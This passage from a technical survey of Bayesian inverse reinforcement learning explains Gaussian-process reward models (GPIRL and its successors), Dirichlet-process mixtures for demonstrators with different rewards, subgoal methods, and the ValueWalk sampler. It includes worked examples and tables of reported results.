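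With a single feature and a prior variance of 1, a common kernel is exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the difference between two states' feature values. Suppose the learner knows that one state has a reward of 1. The rewards of other states then have these distributions:

| Difference from the known state, *d* | Correlation | Expected reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
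| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Far from the known state, the prediction returns to the prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Ordinary Gaussian-process regression learns a function from noisy observations of its values. Demonstrations contain actions but no reward values, so GPIRL needs a likelihood that connects the two. A review, *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), instead describes the use of Gaussian processes in inverse reinforcement learning with noisy reward values as the data.

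### The likelihood

GPIRL uses the maximum-entropy model, in which

$$P(a\mid s,r)=e^{Q^r(s,a)-V^r(s)},\qquad V^r(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q^r(s,a)},$$

and *Q*<sup>r</sup>(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of *V*<sup>r</sup> in the next state. The formula looks like the Boltzmann model with β at 1, but the Q-values differ. The Boltzmann model's Q-values assume optimal behaviour after the current step, while these include the demonstrator's later randomness. This is the choice rule of the randomness-seeking agents that Cao and colleagues analysed. The term *V*<sup>r</sup>(*s*) is the logarithm of the normaliser, so GPIRL avoids the flaw in the 2007 formula.

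Fixing β at 1 costs nothing here, because GPIRL learns the overall scale of the rewards from the data.

In a discounted MDP, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the stochastic policy unchanged under this model. Even a complete policy therefore does not uniquely determine the reward, contrary to what Levine and colleagues state. The zero-mean Gaussian-process prior resolves this ambiguity by favouring rewards centred near zero.

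### Inducing points and relevant features

GPIRL learns rewards directly at only a limited set of feature values, called inducing points. Levine and colleagues used the feature values of all the states in the demonstrations and added random states until they had the number they wanted. If *u* is the list of rewards at these points, the rewards of all states follow by interpolation:

$$r=K_{r,u}K_{u,u}^{-1}u.$$

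Here *K*<sub>u,u</sub> holds the covariances among the inducing points, and *K*<sub>r,u</sub> holds the covariances between all the states and the inducing points. A reward with two constant regions would need only two well-placed inducing points, but an unknown reward needs enough points to cover the range of feature values.

The kernel gives each feature *k* its own weight λ<sub>k</sub>:

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_k\lambda_k(x_k-x'_k)^2\Big).$$

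Two cells of a grid might differ only in that one is three cells farther from the nearest green object. If the weight on that feature is 1, their rewards have a correlation of 0.01 and are practically unrelated. If the weight is 0.01, the correlation is 0.96, so the distance hardly matters. GPIRL learns the weights to determine which features the reward depends on.

This kernel favours rewards that change smoothly. For rewards that jump at a threshold, such as a fixed distance from an object, Levine and colleagues offer a version of it that first passes each feature through an S-shaped curve. The curve stretches the region around a learned threshold and compresses the rest.

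### The joint objective and its degenerate solution

GPIRL searches for the inducing rewards *u* and the kernel settings θ together, by maximising

$$\log P(D\mid r=K_{r,u}K_{u,u}^{-1}u)-\tfrac12u^\top K_{u,u}^{-1}u-\tfrac12\log|K_{u,u}|+\log P(\theta)$$

plus a constant. The first term measures how well the reward explains the demonstrated actions. The second penalises rewards that fit the kernel poorly, such as very different values at two points that the kernel treats as near twins. The third favours simple kernels, under which the inducing rewards vary together.

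Without a correction, the third term would make a reward of zero everywhere the best solution, whatever the demonstrator did. For two inducing points with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the determinant |*K*<sub>u,u</sub>| is 1 − ρ², so the term grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The other terms stay finite if the inducing rewards shrink to zero at the same time.

Levine and colleagues prevent this in two ways. They treat the positions of the inducing points as slightly noisy, which keeps the correlation between different points below 1 as long as at least one feature has a positive weight. They also add −½ tr(*K*<sub>u,u</sub><sup>−2</sup>) to the log prior on the kernel settings. The trace is the sum of the squared entries of the inverse matrix, which grow very large as two points become redundant. In the two-point example with ρ at 0.99, the determinant term adds about 2 and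 the penalty subtracts about 5,000. With ρ at 0.5, the determinant term adds 0.14 and the penalty subtracts 2.2. A further penalty, the sum of log(1 + λ<sub>k</sub>), pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero.

The objective can still have several local maxima. GPIRL maximizes it using its gradient, and with the S-shaped curves it needed random restarts to find a good solution consistently.

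Each optimization step inverts *K*<sub>u,u</sub>, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points. On a grid with 1,024 states, using 128 inducing points instead of all the states makes the inversion about 512 times faster. Interpolation time grows only linearly with the number of states. But each step must also solve the planning problem for the current reward, as PolicyWalk must whenever the policy changes.

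*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) removed that planning step for deterministic tasks with continuous states and actions. It approximates the distribution over action sequences by a Gaussian around the demonstrated one, so only the slope and curvature of the total reward near the demonstration matter. One of its two variants learns the reward with a Gaussian process. The demonstrations need only be locally optimal, like those of a driver who takes every turn perfectly on a needlessly long route. The Gaussian approximation is over the demonstrator's possible action sequences, so it doesn't measure uncertainty about the reward.

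### Where GPIRL stops being Bayesian

Given the inducing rewards, a Gaussian process still gives a distribution over the rewards of all other states. A full Bayesian treatment would average the likelihood over that distribution, but the average has no closed form. Levine and colleagues therefore set the variance of the distribution to zero and keep only its mean. In the table above, this sets the whole last column to zero.

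They then optimise *u* and θ instead of sampling or averaging over them, which gives a single reward function, as in Choi and Kim's MAP method. In a new environment, GPIRL assigns a reward near zero to states unlike any it has learned about, and its output does not distinguish them from states where the demonstrations support a reward of zero.

Levine and colleagues defend the zero variance by arguing that the most likely reward in a new environment has the same form as the mean. This is a fair defence of a point estimate. They also propose two uses for the discarded variance, but leave both for future work. A cautious policy could avoid regions where the reward is uncertain, and a learner could tell the demonstrator which states need more demonstrations.

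Restoring the variance would not be enough for either use. The variance depends on the kernel and the positions of the inducing points, but for a given kernel it is the same after one demonstration as after a thousand. It is also zero at every inducing point, including random ones in places the demonstrator never visited. A usable posterior would need to include uncertainty about *u*.

The prior is not entirely independent of the data, because the penalty against degenerate kernels depends on the positions of the inducing points, which come partly from the demonstrations.

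### Objectworld and the highway

For their main tests, Levine and colleagues built objectworld, a grid with randomly placed objects, each with an inner and an outer colour. An agent can step in four directions or stay put, and each action has a 30% chance of moving it in a different random direction. The features give the distance from a cell to the nearest object of each inner and each outer colour. The reward is positive in cells that are both within three cells of outer colour 1 and within two cells of outer colour 2, negative in other cells within three cells of outer colour 1, and zero elsewhere. The other colours are distractors that don't affect the reward.

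No weighted sum of separate distance features can represent this reward. Suppose the positive and negative values are 1 and −1. The reward is then 0 for a cell near neither colour, −1 for a cell near colour 1 only, and 0 for a cell near colour 2 only. A weighted sum that matched these three values would give −1 for a cell near both colours, where the true reward is 1.

The main experiment used 32 × 32 grids and between 4 and 128 demonstrated paths of eight steps each. Levine and colleagues measured the apprentice's regret on the original grid and on four new grids with the objects in different places, and repeated each test eight times. With 16 or more paths, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that led to policies as good as those from the true reward, even though 16 paths contain only 128 steps and the grid has 1,024 cells. In a second experiment, with 32 paths, GPIRL maintained its performance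 as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12.

GPIRL consistently outperformed its strongest competitors, which were maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (with and without a Laplace prior on its weights) and FIRL, an earlier method that builds nonlinear rewards by constructing features. The comparison with maximum entropy is more informative, because the simulated demonstrators followed exactly the choice rule that both methods assume, and the main difference was the form of the reward. FIRL assumes an optimal demonstrator, so its poorer results partly reflect a wrong model of behaviour. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and they expect maximum entropy to do about as well as GPIRL when good linear features are available.

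The second task was a simulated three-lane highway. The driver could go up to four times the speed of traffic and was supposed to drive as fast as possible, except within two car lengths of a police vehicle, where the limit was twice the speed of traffic. With simulated demonstrations and discrete features, GPIRL was modestly better than the other methods on the original highway but much better on new ones. The other methods had learned rewards that worked on the original highway but depended on the wrong features.

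People also gave between 2 and 16 demonstrations of this policy, and GPIRL again recovered it more accurately than the other methods. Its results were similar with human and simulated demonstrations, which Levine and colleagues take as evidence that the maximum-entropy model describes human mistakes reasonably well. This evidence is thin because the people were trying to follow a policy with a known reward. The experiment therefore covered mistakes in carrying out a task but didn't test whether GPIRL could infer people's own preferences. Similar regret also doesn't show that the model predicts how often people make each mistake.

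### Preference graphs

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, gave each action its own Gaussian process, so the reward can depend on the action as well as the state. They recorded the demonstrations as preference graphs. In each observed state, the actions the demonstrator took rank above all the others, and if there are several such actions, they rank as equals. The probability that action *a* ranks above action *b* is

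$$\Phi\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and σ sets the amount of noise.

Qiao and Beling's method makes the most probable (MAP) reward easier to find than GPIRL does. It calculates the Q-values as if the demonstrated policy were optimal, which makes them linear in the rewards. For fixed kernel settings, finding the MAP reward is then a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one.

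The likelihood has its own normalisation problem, because it multiplies the pairwise comparisons as if they were independent. In a state with five equally good actions, each action should have probability 0.2, but multiplying four comparisons of one half each gives 0.0625. When one action is far better than the rest, the product is close to 1, as it should be. The formula therefore penalises too heavily those rewards under which the demonstrator is nearly indifferent.

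Qiao and Beling keep more uncertainty than GPIRL does. They measure the curvature of the posterior around the MAP reward, which indicates how tightly the data constrain it, but use it only to choose the kernel settings. For new states, they give both a mean and a covariance. Their formula treats the MAP rewards as noisy measurements, though, so for given kernel settings the covariance depends on which states the learner observed, not on how clearly the demonstrator's choices revealed the rewards there.

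In gridworld tests, apprentices using this method reached the demonstrator's goal more often than those using Ng and Russell's linear method, especially when there were few demonstrations. In another test, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The learner observed behaviour in only half of the discretised states, and its policy performed about as well as one based on the true reward. Neither experiment tested the covariance.

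### Stacking Gaussian processes

A kernel on the original features works poorly if states with similar features often have opposite rewards. In a benchmark called binary world, each cell is randomly blue or red, and its features are the nine colours in the surrounding 3 × 3 block. The reward is 1 if exactly four of the nine are blue, −1 if five are, and 0 otherwise. Changing one colour can change the reward from 1 to −1, while two blocks that differ in eight colours can have the same reward. Learning relevance weights doesn't help, because all nine features matter equally.

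*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) therefore stacks Gaussian processes. The first layer maps the original features to latent ones, and the second maps those to rewards. Both layers learn from the demonstrations at the same time, so the first can place states with similar rewards close together.

Jin and colleagues trained the model by variational inference, with a Gaussian distribution over the inducing values of the latent layer. But they kept GPIRL's zero variance for the reward layer and used a single estimate of its inducing rewards. The likelihood also uses only the mean of the latent layer, so the demonstrations affect the spread of that Gaussian only through the kernel and noise settings. The Gaussian helps prevent overfitting during training, but it gives little information about how well the demonstrations determine the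 reward. For new states, they wrote down the full Bayesian prediction but called it computationally intensive and used point estimates instead.

The extra layer improved the point estimate. In binary world, GPIRL and the deep model both performed well on the training grid, but the deep model was significantly better on new grids. It also had lower regret than GPIRL in a version of objectworld with slightly different distances, and it was the least likely to speed near the police on the simulated highway.

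### Gaussian-process priors since 2024

More recent work uses the posterior, mostly in related problems. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, use comparisons between pairs of outcomes, such as physical effort, to infer what a user wants from an assistive robot. They approximate the Gaussian process by a weighted sum of fixed random waves, with a Gaussian prior on the weights. A Laplace approximation then gives a Gaussian posterior centred on the most probable weights, with a spread that depends on the curvature of the log posterior there. The method also infers how reliable the user's choices are. Here the uncertainty does respond to the data, and the method uses it to choose the next comparison. The problem is easier than learning from demonstrations, because the likelihood of a comparison depends directly on the rewards of the two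 outcomes, so computing it requires no planning.

Park and Collins tested the method on 30 simulated users; it has not yet been tested on real ones. The Gaussian-process model kept improving with more comparisons, while a linear model's error in predicting preferences never fell below 10%. The simulated users' rewards came from Gaussian processes with the same type of kernel as the learner's, which favours the nonlinear model. When the rewards came from polynomials, neural networks or a rougher Gaussian process, the error after 1,000 comparisons was still between 6% and 8%.

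*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) comes close to the interactive use that Levine and colleagues proposed, but it learns constraints instead of rewards. Its algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the unknown limits on a demonstrator's movements and picks start and goal states for new demonstrations that should reduce the uncertainty. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) uses Gaussian priors over rewards to prepare an agent for tasks not yet specified. One prior treats the rewards of all states as independent, and another keeps the rewards of related states close. For inverse reinforcement learning itself, Bajgar and colleagues use a Gaussian process over Q-values in continuous state spaces (see the section on variational methods).

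Researchers still use Objectworld, which was built to test GPIRL, to evaluate newer methods. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) used 32 × 32 grids with 50 objects to test rewards based on distances in a curved feature space. Their method had lower regret than linear maximum entropy and a neural network, but they did not compare it with GPIRL, and they fitted a single reward function by maximum likelihood.

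## Several demonstrators with different rewards: Dirichlet-process mixtures

The methods so far fit a single reward function to all the demonstrations. When the demonstrations come from people with opposed aims, that reward describes none of them. Suppose two people face the one-state choice from the introduction, with β at 2. One has reward (1, 0) and takes the first action in nine of ten choices, while the other has reward (0, 1) and takes it in one of ten. The pooled data contain ten choices of each action, so the best single reward makes the two actions equally good. Separate rewards for the two people would make the same data about 1,500 times as likely. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the posterior only becomes more certain that the actions are equally good, when neither person values them equally.

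In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) used a driving simulator in which one person imitated four styles of driving, ranging from avoiding all collisions to hitting every car. An apprentice that treated all the drives as one driver's earned less reward than one that first sorted them into groups. The same problem arises when people compare language-model answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that anonymous comparisons from people with different rewards don't determine even the average of those rewards.

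### The Chinese restaurant rule

A mixture model sorts the trajectories into groups and gives each group one reward function. Inferring a separate reward from each trajectory would also avoid averaging different rewards together, but one trajectory often contains too little evidence, and separate inference would not use the trajectories of similar demonstrators. The Dirichlet process is a prior for mixtures whose number of groups is unknown.

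The Chinese restaurant rule describes how this prior forms groups. Customers enter a restaurant one at a time and tend to sit at popular tables, but each has some chance of starting a new one. The customers are trajectories, the tables are groups, and everyone at a table shares a reward function. If *n* trajectories already have groups, *n*<sub>k</sub> of them in group *k*, the next trajectory follows the probabilities

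$$P(\text{group }k)=\frac{n_k}{n+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{new group})=\frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}.$$

The concentration parameter α sets how readily new groups form.

*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) derives the rule from an ordinary mixture of *K* groups. The groups' shares of the population have a Dirichlet prior (a distribution over lists of proportions) with every parameter equal to α/*K*. Averaging over the unknown shares gives group *k* a probability of (*n*<sub>k</sub> + α/*K*)/(*n* + α). As *K* grows without limit, this approaches *n*<sub>k</sub>/(*n* + α) for each occupied group, and the empty groups together have a probability of α/(*n* + α).

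Suppose six trajectories are in a group with reward (1, 0), three are in a group with reward (0, 1), and α is 1. A new trajectory contains three choices of the second action. A new group's reward is unknown, so the learner averages the likelihood over the prior on rewards. With independent standard normal priors on the two rewards, the average is 0.320. Multiplying each group's prior probability by its likelihood and rescaling gives the last column.

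| Option | Prior probability | Likelihood of the choices | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the (1, 0) group | 60% | 0.0017 | 0.4% |
| Join the (0, 1) group | 30% | 0.683 | 86.1% |
| Start a new group | 10% | 0.320 | 13.4% |

With α at 5, the probability of a new group would be 44%.

Formally, a Dirichlet process is a distribution over distributions. It has two parameters, α and a base distribution *G*<sub>0</sub>, which is the prior for the reward function of a new group. Each draw from the process is a distribution *G* over reward functions. For any division of the space of reward functions into regions *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>r</sub>, the probabilities that *G* gives to the regions follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α*G*<sub>0</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>), …, α*G*<sub>0</sub>(*X*<sub>r</sub>). *G* is discrete even when *G*<sub>0</sub> is continuous, so separate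 draws from *G* can give the same reward function. Trajectories with the same reward function form a group. Averaging over *G* gives the restaurant rule.

The choice of α therefore implies a belief about the number of groups. For 20 trajectories, the expected number of groups under the prior is 3.6 if α is 1 and 8.5 if α is 5. This number keeps growing slowly as trajectories are added, so a small extra group in the results is weak evidence for another kind of person.

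### Choi and Kim's mixture model

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) combines the Dirichlet process with the Boltzmann likelihood, including its normaliser. The model generates data in three steps:

1. Each trajectory gets a group by the restaurant rule.
2. Each group gets a reward function, a weighted sum of features whose weights come from a prior such as a normal distribution.
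3. The demonstrator chooses each action in the trajectory with Boltzmann probabilities under the group's reward.

The reward cannot change within a trajectory, but one person's trajectories can fall into several groups, for instance if the person drives differently when late for work.

The sampler alternates between updating the groups and updating the rewards. To update a trajectory's group, it proposes a group by the restaurant rule, applied to all the other trajectories. This is legitimate because the rule gives a grouping the same probability whatever order the trajectories arrive in, so any of them can count as the last. If the proposal is a new group, the sampler draws a reward for it from the prior. It accepts the move with probability

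$$\min\left(1,\frac{P(X\mid r_{\text{proposed}})}{P(X\mid r_{\text{current}})}\right),$$

where *X* is the trajectory. The sizes of the groups don't appear in the ratio because they have already influenced the proposal. Starting a new group gets harder as the number of features grows, because a reward drawn blindly from the prior seldom explains a trajectory better than one already fitted to similar trajectories.

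For the rewards, Choi and Kim use the gradient of the posterior. With *f*(*r*) as the prior density of a group's reward times the likelihood of all the group's trajectories, the sampler proposes

$$r^*=r+\frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla\log f(r)+\tau\varepsilon,$$

where ε is standard normal noise and τ sets the step size. If *f* were a standard normal density, *r* were 2 and τ were 0.5, the proposals would centre on 1.75, closer to the peak at zero. PolicyWalk, by contrast, picks a neighbouring reward without regard to direction.

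The gradient makes uphill proposals more likely than their reverses, so the simple ratio of posterior densities would give a biased sample. The Metropolis–Hastings test corrects for this by accepting with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{f(r^*)\,g(r^*,r)}{f(r)\,g(r,r^*)}\right),$$

where *g*(*x*, *y*) is the density of proposing *y* from *x*. The paper's printed formula for *g* has the gradient term with the wrong sign, which would bias the samples if the code had the same error.

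The fitted model is also a prior for a new trajectory. After *M* trajectories, the next one has the reward of group *k* with probability *n*<sub>k</sub>/(*M* + α) and a new reward with probability α/(*M* + α). Choi and Kim weight each option by how well it explains the new trajectory and average the rewards over all the samples. An apprentice can maximize its expected return by planning for this average, as the mean-reward theorem of 2007 implies.

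To avoid further sampling, they replace the continuum of possible new rewards with a single one, the MAP reward for the new trajectory alone. This overstates the probability of a new group, because the best-fitting reward has a higher likelihood than the average one. In the example above, it raises that probability from 13.4% to 26.5%.

### Gridworld, highway and Mario

Choi and Kim compared their model with running Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning separately on each trajectory, and with the mixture method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, which requires the user to specify a maximum number of groups.

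The first test used an 8 × 8 grid with three random reward functions and trajectories of 40 steps. Neither mixture improved on separate inference when there were few trajectories per reward function, but both did when there were more. With more trajectories, the Dirichlet-process model also lost significantly less return than the other mixture, whether that mixture's maximum number of groups was the true number or two or three times as many.

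On a simulated highway, two drivers liked speed and avoided collisions but preferred opposite lanes, and a third drove more slowly and tried to hit other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories. The F-score measures how well the inferred groups match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Return lost | F-score | Groups found | Return lost, new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
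| Separate inference | 0.52 | – | – | 0.41 |
| Fixed mixture, at most 3 groups | 4.53 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| Fixed mixture, at most 6 groups | 0.89 | 0.96 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 0.35 | 0.98 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 0.36 | 0.99 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

The fixed mixture did worst when its maximum number of groups equalled the true number. Choi and Kim attribute this to local optima, which spare groups apparently helped the algorithm avoid. Much of the Dirichlet process's advantage over the fixed mixture therefore comes from better search. Its improvement over separate inference, from 0.52 to about 0.35, better measures the benefit of sharing data among similar drivers.

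The third test used the video game Mario Bros, with three trajectories from each of four players. One was good at both collecting coins and killing enemies, one only collected coins, one only killed enemies, and one rushed through the level and did neither. The model produced five groups. It put one of the coin collector's trajectories with those of the player who was good at both, and it split the enemy killer's three trajectories between two groups. The rewards for those two groups differed mainly in the penalty for coins, with weights of −1.00 and −0.42. The learner had only a simulator of the game, so Choi and Kim switched to relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning for the rewards, which doesn't need the transition probabilities.

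*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) combined Dirichlet-process clustering with a maximum-entropy model and compared this method with Choi and Kim's. The test used a simulated robot that sorted onions either by inspecting them one by one or by rolling its gripper over many at once. The new method lost less value than Choi and Kim's, but the difference in sorting was small. Of 12 blemished onions, the demonstrator removed four by careful inspection, the new method three and Choi and Kim's method two.

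Bighashdel and colleagues replaced the weighted sum of features with neural networks that share their first layers across groups. Their model outperformed Choi and Kim's, especially in versions of objectworld and binary world with several nonlinear rewards. In binary world tests with one to six true rewards, fixing the number of groups at two or five increased the loss when the true number was different. When the model inferred the number instead, concentration parameters between 0.5 and 1 worked best, while lower values gave too few groups and higher values too many. The method samples the groups but optimises the networks, so it gives no posterior over each group's reward function.

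### A test with known groups, 2026

Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, returned to linear rewards on a 10 × 10 objectworld grid. One kind of demonstrator liked red objects and disliked blue ones, and the other had the opposite preferences. Each kind supplied ten trajectories of 20 steps. The sampler used an α of 5 and random-walk proposals for the rewards instead of Choi and Kim's gradient.

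The adjusted Rand index scores a grouping by whether it correctly places each pair of trajectories in the same group or in different groups. A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. After 500 sweeps, each of which updates every assignment and every group's reward once, the sampler scored 1.000. A maximum-entropy baseline with a single reward scored 0 because it puts all the trajectories in one group, which always scores 0 when there are really two.

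The inferred rewards were much less accurate than the groups. Katupilla and Lakshminath scaled the true and inferred weight vectors to length 1 and found an average distance of 1.355 between them. Perpendicular vectors of that length are 1.414 apart, so the inferred weights pointed in directions almost unrelated to the true ones. Some of this error was unavoidable because the grid happened to contain no blue or yellow objects, so the weights on those colours had no effect on behaviour. The demonstrators who liked blue just avoided red, and the sampler only had to separate those who sought red from those who avoided it.

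The score also depended on the length of the run. A run of 300 sweeps with the same α ended with three groups and a score of 0.458, as did runs with α at 1 and 3. Raising α to 7 gave four groups and a score of 0.667, and raising it to 10 gave four groups and 0.547. A run of 100 sweeps scored 0.800. These are single runs, so they can't show which α is best, but the large differences suggest that the sampler had not converged. One likely reason is that its steps were too small. A typical proposal changed each weight by 0.01, while the prior had a standard deviation of 1, so even 500 steps in random directions would move a weight by only about 0.2.

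Adding a third kind of demonstrator, who liked black objects and disliked green ones, reduced the score to 0.58. Trying four values of α did not help. Katupilla and Lakshminath then searched 20 random grids for one with red, blue and black objects. They found only one, and the score on it was 0.48. They report that the sampler found the right number of groups in every run, but they also describe it repeatedly merging the second and third kinds on that grid. A mixture can separate demonstrators only as far as their behaviour differs in the given environment, and they attribute the merging to the two kinds visiting many of the same cells.

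They also tried splitting the trajectories among several processors. Eight processors made the sampler 4.8 times as fast but cut the score to 0.140, and 16 cut it to 0.035, little better than chance. Each processor updated its own copy of every group's weights, and the program treated two copies as the same group only if their weights agreed to within a millionth. A single accepted proposal was enough to break the match, so copies of one group became separate groups. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose updating the weights on one processor and sending them to the others.

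### Fixed groups, and grouping by behaviour

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fit their mixture with expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that each trajectory belongs to each group. The second refits each group's reward, weighting every trajectory by its probability of belonging to that group. The method keeps the uncertainty about membership but gives only a point estimate of each group's reward.

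Choosing too many groups may do little harm. In a small grid with puddles, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues allowed five groups for two kinds of demonstrator, one who avoided the puddles and one who ignored them. The algorithm found two distinct policies, and the other three groups duplicated them. A fixed number of groups also suits large models. *MiCRo* (2025) models language-model preferences with a mixture of a fixed number of reward functions, whose weights depend on the prompt.

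Most methods for inferring several reward functions still work only with discrete states, according to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026). In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) attribute the scarcity of Bayesian nonparametric methods in continuous spaces to the amount of computation they require. They propose grouping trajectories by similarity of behaviour before inferring any rewards, so that each group becomes an ordinary problem with one reward. Their method needs no preset number of groups, and it grouped trajectories better than a generative method that needed one. The risk is that similar behaviour and similar rewards do not always occur together. For example, two people heading for the same place from opposite sides of a grid move in opposite directions, and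 only a model of their reward shows that they have the same goal.

### A shared prior across tasks

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, give each demonstration its own reward function instead of sorting demonstrations into groups. The reward functions all come from a common prior, which the learner also infers. If most demonstrators turn out to value safety, the learner expects the next one to value it too. This approach suits the data better than a Dirichlet process when the demonstrators all differ a little instead of falling into a few distinct types.

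Their model also puts a Gamma prior on β, so demonstrators can differ in reliability. It requires the rewards of all states to be non-negative and sum to one, to separate β from the scale of the rewards.

The simplest of their algorithms draws a prior, rewards and values of β at random and weights each draw by how well it explains all the demonstrations together. This becomes very inefficient as demonstrations are added. If one random reward in ten explained a demonstration well, only one draw in ten billion would explain ten demonstrations well. They used MCMC for harder problems.

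Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf consider the Boltzmann form hard to justify and replace β with a prior on how much return the demonstrator loses. The learner first infers the demonstrator's policy from the observed actions, then favours reward functions under which that policy would lose little return.

In their experiments on random MDPs with one 50-step demonstration per task, the shared prior led to better policies than their earlier sampler, which assumes one reward for all tasks. The advantage grew as the number of tasks increased to 20. The earlier sampler slowly got worse as tasks were added, since each had a different reward.

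### Subgoals within one demonstration

A person's aim can also change partway through a demonstration. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) applies the restaurant rule to individual state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. Each group of pairs has a subgoal, which is a reward of *c* in one state and zero everywhere else. The method thus explains complex behaviour using a combination of simple rewards.

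The model allows only states that the demonstrator visited as subgoals, so it assumes that the demonstrator reached every subgoal. This restriction lets the algorithm do all its planning at the start, solving one planning problem for each distinct visited state. On a 20 × 20 grid, this planning took 15.3 seconds, but each iteration then took 0.21 seconds, compared with 3.27 seconds for the Bayesian method of 2007. The subgoal method therefore took less total time for runs of more than five iterations.

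The subgoal method succeeded most clearly on a loop, in which the demonstrator passed through three places and returned to the start. A single reward function that depends only on the current state can't explain why someone leaves a place and later heads back to it. Three methods that assume one reward, including the Bayesian one, failed to match the demonstrated actions, while the subgoal method found all four subgoals.

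However, Michini and How ignore the order of the steps, so two consecutive steps are no more likely to share a subgoal than two distant ones. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018), Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues point out that the method also doesn't learn how the subgoals relate to one another or give a policy that generalises the demonstrator's strategy. They replaced the restaurant rule with priors that link steps close together in space or time. Their version performed significantly better than the original on every task they tried, even when the true reward was spread over many states and the subgoal assumption was wrong.

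## Sampling Q-values instead of rewards: ValueWalk, 2024

Michini and How's subgoal method could do all its planning at the start because it was limited to a short list of simple rewards. A sampler that searches the whole space of reward functions can't do this, because it needs the optimal Q-values for every reward it proposes. PolicyWalk avoids replanning while the optimal policy stays the same, but in a large state space even a small change in the rewards often changes the best action in some state.

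ValueWalk, a 2024 sampler by Bajgar and colleagues, computes rewards from Q-values instead of the other way around. Each step proposes a set of Q-values, which give the likelihood directly, and then works out the corresponding reward function.

### From Q-values to rewards

The Bellman equation defines each Q-value in terms of other Q-values, so solving it for Q takes repeated updates. Solving it for the reward takes one subtraction:

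$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Any list of numbers can serve as a proposal. With discounting, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution for each reward function, so if the formula turns a list of Q-values into a reward *R*, those are the optimal Q-values for *R*.

Suppose an agent can stay in its current room or move to the other one, and γ is 0.9. The table shows two proposals, which differ only in the Q-value of staying in room 1.

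| Room and action | First proposal, Q | Reward | Second proposal, Q | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, stay | 8 | −0.1 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Room 1, move | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Room 2, stay | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Room 2, move | 8 | −0.1 | 8 | −0.55 |

In the first proposal, the best Q-value in room 1 is 9, so the reward for staying there is 8 − 0.9 × 9 = −0.1. Computing Q-values from rewards takes longer. Value iteration, which starts from zero and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, takes 44 rounds to get within 1% of the Q-value of 10 for staying in room 2. PolicyWalk's policy iteration takes fewer rounds, but each round requires solving a system of equations.

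The second proposal makes staying in room 1 better than leaving. PolicyWalk would then have to find a new policy, while ValueWalk does the same subtraction as before.

If β is 1 and the demonstrator left room 1 once and stayed in room 2 once, the likelihood is 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.644 under the first proposal and 0.378 × 0.881 = 0.333 under the second.

### Carrying the prior over

The prior is a distribution over rewards, but the walk moves through Q-values, and equal volumes of Q-values don't correspond to equal volumes of rewards. ValueWalk corrects for this with a determinant:

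$$p_Q(Q)=p_R(R)\,\det(I-\gamma\bar P),\qquad R=(I-\gamma\bar P)Q.$$

The matrix *P̄* holds the transition probabilities between state-action pairs when the agent takes the best action in each new state. The determinant measures how much a small region of Q-values shrinks when converted to rewards. It is always positive and changes only when the best action changes in some state, so the sampler can store it between steps.

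In the example, the determinant is 0.1 for the first proposal. It is 0.01 for the second, under which the agent stays in whichever room it starts in. With independent standard normal priors on the four rewards, a simple sampler at the first proposal would accept a move to the second about once in 35 tries, compared with about once in 3.5 tries if the determinant were left out.

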